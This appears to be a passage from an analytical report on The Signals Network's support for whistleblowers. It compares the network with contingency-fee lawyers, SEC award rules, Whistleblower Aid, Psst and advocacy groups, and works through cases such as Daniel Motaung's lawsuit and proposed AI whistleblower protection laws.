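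The money does not seem to have grown as fast as the caseload. TSN's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2023), an earlier edition of the leaflet, reports $100,000 in direct payments from the fund in a year when TSN supported 41 people. If the $105,000 in the newer budget covers roughly the same kind of spending, TSN now has about half as much per client as it did then.

### Work after disclosure

After clients have made their disclosures, TSN looks for possible jobs, fellowships and business opportunities for them. Some also continue with therapy or get advice on campaigning for reform. AIWI's list includes "job placement", which sounds firmer than TSN's promise to "identify" opportunities. TSN has not published how many clients find work again, how long that takes or how long its support usually lasts.

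In the Dutch survey, 17 of the 27 whistleblowers (63%) had a paid job, against 76% of the matched group. Yet about 81% of the whistleblowers described the effect on their work as very negative, and a similar share said the same of their income. This suggests that many kept or found a job but that whistleblowing still harmed their careers, so counting the clients who return to work would not be enough to judge TSN's career help.

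#### Daniel Motaung

Daniel Motaung's case shows how long someone may need support. In 2019 he moved from South Africa to Nairobi to work for Sama, a contractor that moderated content for Facebook's parent company, Meta. The job paid about $2 an hour, and he spent his days watching graphic material, including videos of beheadings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* reports his court filings' claim that Sama had advertised for workers such as "call centre agents" without warning them about the graphic material. He developed PTSD, severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. When he tried to organise his colleagues, Sama fired him. The company maintains that he had bullied and coerced them.

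TSN's legal support allowed Motaung to tell his story to Time, which published it in February 2022. TSN then provided psychological support and helped him campaign for better conditions. He met British members of parliament in June 2022 and spoke at a UNESCO conference in Paris in February 2023. In a testimonial on TSN's website, he writes that he "had no one" in his corner before TSN came along.

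His job caused his PTSD years before he spoke to the press. Therapy for someone like him has to treat the original injury as well as the strain of disclosure. His history shows why the Dutch researchers could not attribute all the illness they found to whistleblowing.

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022, with help from the British nonprofit Foxglove. He wants compensation for current and former Sama employees, protection for union rights, an independent audit of the Nairobi office, and the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own. Meta argued that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. It lost the jurisdiction argument in February 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024. AP reported that by then about 185 other moderators had brought a second case over their mass dismissal, seeking $1.6 billion.

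The judge was due to issue rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed them. Naftali Wambalo, one of the other moderators, told Capital FM (2026) that the delays were adding to the psychological harm. In April the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, and summoned a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The two cases now run together, but almost four years after Motaung sued, the court had not set a date for the main hearing.

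The Signals Network still describes its psychological support for Motaung as "ongoing", but its account of his lawsuit stops in 2023, with Meta's appeal undecided. The support therefore lasted at least a year after the Time article and may well continue today. A few months of therapy after publication would have ended long before the first appeal in his case.

#### Hugo

"Hugo" is the alias of a nuclear engineer who was part of the management at the Tricastin power plant in southern France. From 2018 he complained internally that the plant's operator, EDF, was breaking safety rules, and he accuses it of hiding the seriousness of a leak from the nuclear regulator. He says that harassment followed, and he went on long-term sick leave. TSN began helping with legal support and media coverage before Le Monde published his story in November 2021. Hugo has also thanked TSN for logistical, financial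 and psychological help. He writes that without the psychological support he would not have had the strength to continue.

His complaint led police to search both the plant and the regulator's offices in Lyon in September 2022, as Lindgaard (2022) reported in *Nucléaire : perquisitions à la centrale EDF du Tricastin*. One of his lawyers, William Bourdon, had joined TSN's network of pro bono lawyers by 2018, although TSN does not say whether it introduced the two men.

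In October 2022 Hugo was still an EDF employee but had been waiting for a new post since November 2021. He had turned down the first offers as fit for "a broom cupboard". EDF then offered him a job drawing up budgets and another developing software tools. His lawyers replied that neither suited an expert in reactor physics and safety, and that the offers could amount to retaliation. EDF declined to comment on that accusation.

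Hugo wanted to stay in nuclear power, which he called "a real passion". EDF operates every commercial nuclear plant in France, so TSN had little chance of finding him an equivalent job with a competitor.

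## How the model differs from law firms and advocacy groups

A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings would have had little reason to take Hugo's case, because Hugo wanted a suitable job in nuclear power and a complaint about French reactor safety does not lead to a government award. TSN could help him because donors pay for its work. Donors also support most legal nonprofits and advocacy groups, but those groups offer different kinds of help. The table shows typical arrangements, though individual organisations vary.

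| | Law firm paid from winnings | Legal nonprofit | TSN | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client, out of money won | Donors | Donors, plus lawyers who work for free | Donors |
| Attractive cases | Large sums to recover | Public interest, strong legal claim | Public interest, often with a journalist involved | Cases that show why a law should change |
| Help given | Filings and lawsuits | Legal help, sometimes security and media | Legal help, therapy, safety, grants, job search | Campaigns, guides, referrals |
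| Publicity | Client decides, but early publicity can cost an award | Client decides with a lawyer | Client decides with TSN's advice | Group runs the campaign |
| After the legal case | Help usually ends | Varies | Help can continue | Campaign continues |

### Contingency fees and awards

Many American whistleblower lawyers work on contingency. *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a contact page on the encrypted tip line Hush Line, calls them "free until they win your case". If they win, they take a percentage of the money, which is compensation from the employer in a retaliation lawsuit and may be a whistleblower award in a fraud case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, provided they exceed $1 million.

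The SEC fined Deutsche Bank's investment business $19 million for misleading investors about its use of environmental and social criteria. Desiree Fixler, the former executive who exposed this, could in theory have received $1.9 million to $5.7 million, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Assuming her lawyer took a third, the fee would be about $630,000 to $1.9 million. On the same terms, sanctions of $1.1 million would produce a fee of only $37,000 to $110,000, possibly after years of work, and sanctions of $900,000 would produce nothing. Contingency lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer cases with large fines.

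Many cases of great public interest carry no award. Daniel Motaung complained about pay and trauma among content moderators in Nairobi, and Anika Collier Navaroli complained about how Twitter handled dangerous speech. Neither complaint was about the kind of financial fraud that SEC awards cover.

Warnings about artificial intelligence often have the same problem, because if a company has broken no law, there is no fine to share. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He and 12 other current and former AI company employees later complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An AI employee may still have a claim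 if the company misled investors about its technology, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out.

### The cost of going to the press first

Fixler received no SEC award because she went to The Wall Street Journal first. Deutsche Bank had dismissed her in March 2021. SEC staff opened an investigation on the day the newspaper published her allegations and contacted her two days later. She filed the official tip form the next day. She then spent two years and more than 100 hours helping the investigators, according to Wanamaker's *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* (2026).

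The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), issued on 9 April, blacks out Fixler's name, but the *Fixler complaint* (2026), her court challenge, includes the decision. The law requires a whistleblower to provide information "voluntarily", which under the SEC's rule means before the SEC, Congress or certain other authorities ask for it. Fixler argued that the word should have its ordinary meaning, and that SEC staff had repeatedly called her cooperation voluntary. The commissioners replied that staff comments could not bind them. They also refused to waive the rule, since they had never done so solely because someone had contributed a lot to an investigation.

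Eight days later, a federal appeals court decided the case of an anonymous whistleblower whom TSN had supported with a brief. Writing for the court in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rogers (2026) upheld the same rule but ordered the SEC to reconsider its refusal to make an exception. The SEC had dismissed Doe's request in a footnote without addressing the earlier exceptions he cited. The decision may not help Fixler much in the appeal she filed on 4 May, because the SEC did compare her case with three earlier exceptions in its order. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26A292* (2026), Doe had until 20 November to ask for further review.

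Stephen Kohn, who represents Fixler and argued Doe's appeal, says that SEC investigations can stay confidential for years and that press coverage gets the government to act. His firm, where Wanamaker also works, has an interest in winning, but Fixler's case supports his point, since the article prompted an investigation the day it appeared. Schepis (2025) also argues, in a law review, that refusing awards to people who go to the media first undermines the programme's purpose. These are good reasons to change the rule. Still, Fixler could have avoided the problem by filing the form before the article came out, and Judge Rogers noted that Doe could have told the SEC first or at the same time as the press.

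Filing on the same day may not be enough in future. The SEC now pays only when a tip directly prompts an investigation, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, which concerns a separate case in another appeals court. On that reading, someone who files a tip the day before an article appears could still lose the award if officials act on the article rather than the tip.

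TSN opposes the SEC's approach. In *TSN joins partner organizations in pushing the SEC to accept more whistleblower filings*, TSN legal fellow Zeke Rogers cites Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernie Madoff's fraud, got no response and then went to the media. Rogers writes that Markopolos would have been ineligible for an award under the SEC's interpretation. The example is a poor argument against the rule on voluntary tips, because Markopolos went to the SEC first, but it works better against the narrow reading of which tips prompt an investigation.

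For a potential client, the order of steps matters more than the choice between TSN and a law firm. Anyone with evidence of securities fraud is better off seeing a lawyer who handles awards before speaking to a reporter. The SEC requires anonymous tipsters who want an award to have a lawyer. A contingency lawyer has a financial reason to keep the client quiet until the tip is filed. TSN lacks that incentive because it takes no share of an award, and its close ties to journalists could lead it to favour speaking to the press sooner. The tax authority's award programme is more forgiving because it does not require information to be voluntary.

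### Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project

Whistleblower Aid is probably the closest American equivalent to TSN. John Tye, a former State Department official who had blown the whistle on US surveillance, and the lawyer Mark Zaid founded it in 2017, the same year as TSN. Whistleblower Aid charges clients nothing and raises money from foundations and the public. For Frances Haugen, who disclosed thousands of internal Facebook documents in 2021, it hired three law firms, a public relations firm, and temporary staff to redact documents for Congress. It also paid for her flights to Washington.

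TSN is not unusual in combining free lawyers with media and practical help. Whistleblower Aid is also larger, with expenses of about $2.1 million in 2024, nearly three times TSN's 2025–26 budget. It is the better choice for an intelligence employee, because national security cases are a poor fit for TSN. Whistleblower Aid will not help anyone leak classified information, but it directs people who have such information to investigators with security clearances.

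The Government Accountability Project is older than TSN and more involved in changing the law. Its *Support Whistleblowers Today* shows that it too relies on donations and that its legal director, Tom Devine, has testified before Congress. The two organizations represented Navaroli together, and TSN joined the Government Accountability Project's brief in another SEC case, about a person who had applied for an award without a lawyer. According to TSN's Rogers, the SEC held that person to the standard of an attorney because they regularly followed financial news. Someone who needs a lawyer experienced in US whistleblower law and congressional hearings may well do better with the Government Accountability Project than with TSN's small legal team.

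TSN still stands out for the range of its non-legal help, from therapy to job hunting. Whistleblower Aid also offers some support beyond legal work, so the difference is one of emphasis. TSN works in more countries than a practice built around US law easily could, and names clients or media partners in countries including Canada, South Africa and Indonesia. Its legal help for undecided employees, the biggest addition to its service since 2018, is the part that other organisations can most easily match.

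### Psst and the problem of going first

Jennifer Gibson, TSN's first legal director, worked on Motaung's case there and later co-founded Psst, a nonprofit for people who have a worrying piece of information but don't want to risk their careers over it alone. She said in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that some of the people asking for help knew something important, "but not enough to risk everything".

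Psst launched an encrypted online "safe" in January 2025. Technology and government employees select their industry, employer and area of concern from menus and leave a description. They can ask to speak to a free lawyer immediately, or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports a similar concern. Psst's lawyers look for matches and put two people in touch only if both agree. The two can then decide together whether to take the matter further.

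Coming forward as a group can make individual sources harder to identify. When former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil firms, Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information, Gibson told TIME. The safe is vulnerable because a Psst lawyer can decrypt its contents. An opponent could sue for the key, and legal privilege doesn't stop people who are willing to break the law.

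So far, Psst has mostly worked like a conventional legal nonprofit. In its first year, it received about 100 requests for help, including submissions to the safe from 55 employees, and found at least one match. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away. Psst also found an employment lawyer for Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, at no cost to him.

One match is a modest result, but matching should improve quickly if more people use the safe. Doubling the number of people from 55 to 110 raises the number of possible pairs from 1,485 to 5,995, though a match also requires both people to know about the same problem. Psst suits someone at a large technology company who can wait. It works only in English and does not cover most industries, so a nurse or a factory manager would need a different service.

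### Dividing support from litigation

Foxglove, the British nonprofit behind Motaung's lawsuit in Kenya, handles the litigation while TSN provides psychological support and helps him campaign. TSN's one public case of 2025 had a similar division of labor. Paul Hoffman represented Victoria Flores in her lawsuit against the sheriff, according to TSN, which helped with security and her approach to the press.

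Under this arrangement, a client can continue therapy after the lawsuit ends and has support from someone whose job does not depend on winning. Motaung's lawsuit seeks compensation and better conditions for other moderators as well as for him, so Foxglove has to consider many people's interests, while TSN can concentrate on his. However, a client may have to tell a painful story to two teams and remember which conversations are privileged.

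### Campaigning for better laws

The Signals Network supports clients who campaign, but says it is "not an advocacy group for specific causes other than better protections for whistleblowers". It therefore backed Motaung's efforts to reform content moderation without campaigning for that reform itself.

TSN's support for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act fits that limit. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and more than 20 groups endorsed it, including TSN, Psst and the Government Accountability Project, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Grassley's office. The bill would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues compare this with California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only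 when the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The bill protects reports inside a company and to outside authorities, but AIWI recommends that it also protect public disclosure when those routes fail or the danger is imminent. Without that change, an AI engineer who goes straight to a newspaper, as many of TSN's clients have done, could remain unprotected. TSN was right to back the bill because even an imperfect law would help employees who report to the government, but it would do less for clients who go to the press.

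TSN's defence of state AI laws stretches its self-imposed limit further. In December 2025 it signed a letter urging Congress not to override those laws. The Signals Network's *Standing Up for State AI Protections and Whistleblowers* gives a reason that falls within TSN's remit, which is that state protections offer AI workers a safer way to raise concerns. But the letter, from the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and its allies, also asks Congress to act on the dangers whistleblowers have raised, including risks to children, which is partly an argument about how to regulate AI.

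The National Whistleblower Center led that letter, according to MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*. Law reform is central to the Center's work. Its website has a page for finding an attorney but gives much more space to campaigns, such as those to protect the False Claims Act, speed up SEC awards and save the tax authority's whistleblower programme. It asks supporters to write to their senators. A whistleblower who needs a therapist next week would do better to contact TSN, but the Center may be more useful to one whose case has exposed a bad rule.

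The Center also has close ties to lawyers who earn money from awards. Kohn, who represents Fixler, is counsel on the brief the National Whistleblower Center (2026) filed against the SEC's restrictions. A win would help whistleblowers and would probably bring firms like his more paying clients.

### News value, capacity and donors

TSN's links with journalists may lead it to favour cases that make good stories. This is an inference, based on the many clients referred by reporters and the mention of "published reports" that remains in its mission statement. The evidence against it is that TSN no longer requires a journalist's involvement and nearly all its clients stay anonymous. But anonymous sources can also produce front-page stories, and TSN has to choose among far more requests than it can handle. Contingency lawyers instead favour cases that could bring in large sums. Someone with evidence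 of falsified maintenance records at a small hospital, for example, could struggle to get help from either.

TSN acknowledges that its capacity is limited and has said it cannot respond to everyone. A law firm can use the fee from one large award to pay for its next few cases, whereas TSN earns nothing when it succeeds and may attract more requests. Whistleblower Aid has the same problem, and in 2024 it spent about $780,000 more than it received.

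Donors may also have their own interests. In its impact report, The Signals Network thanks the Future of Life Institute, the MacArthur, Knight and Tides foundations, The New York Times and others, without giving amounts. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, so it stands to benefit when insiders expose AI companies or when states keep the power to regulate them. This could influence which cases TSN takes or which laws it supports, but that is an inference, and the evidence for it is weak. Technology and AI together accounted for only 11% of the people TSN supported in 2025, and groups with other donors signed the same letters.

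Funding from The New York Times creates a more practical conflict, because the newspaper might publish a TSN client's story or be the subject of a client's complaint. TSN works with many competing newsrooms, which reduces the risk that it will steer sources towards one of them. A client with a story about AI or the media can still ask TSN how much the relevant donor gives and whether that donor has any say over cases.
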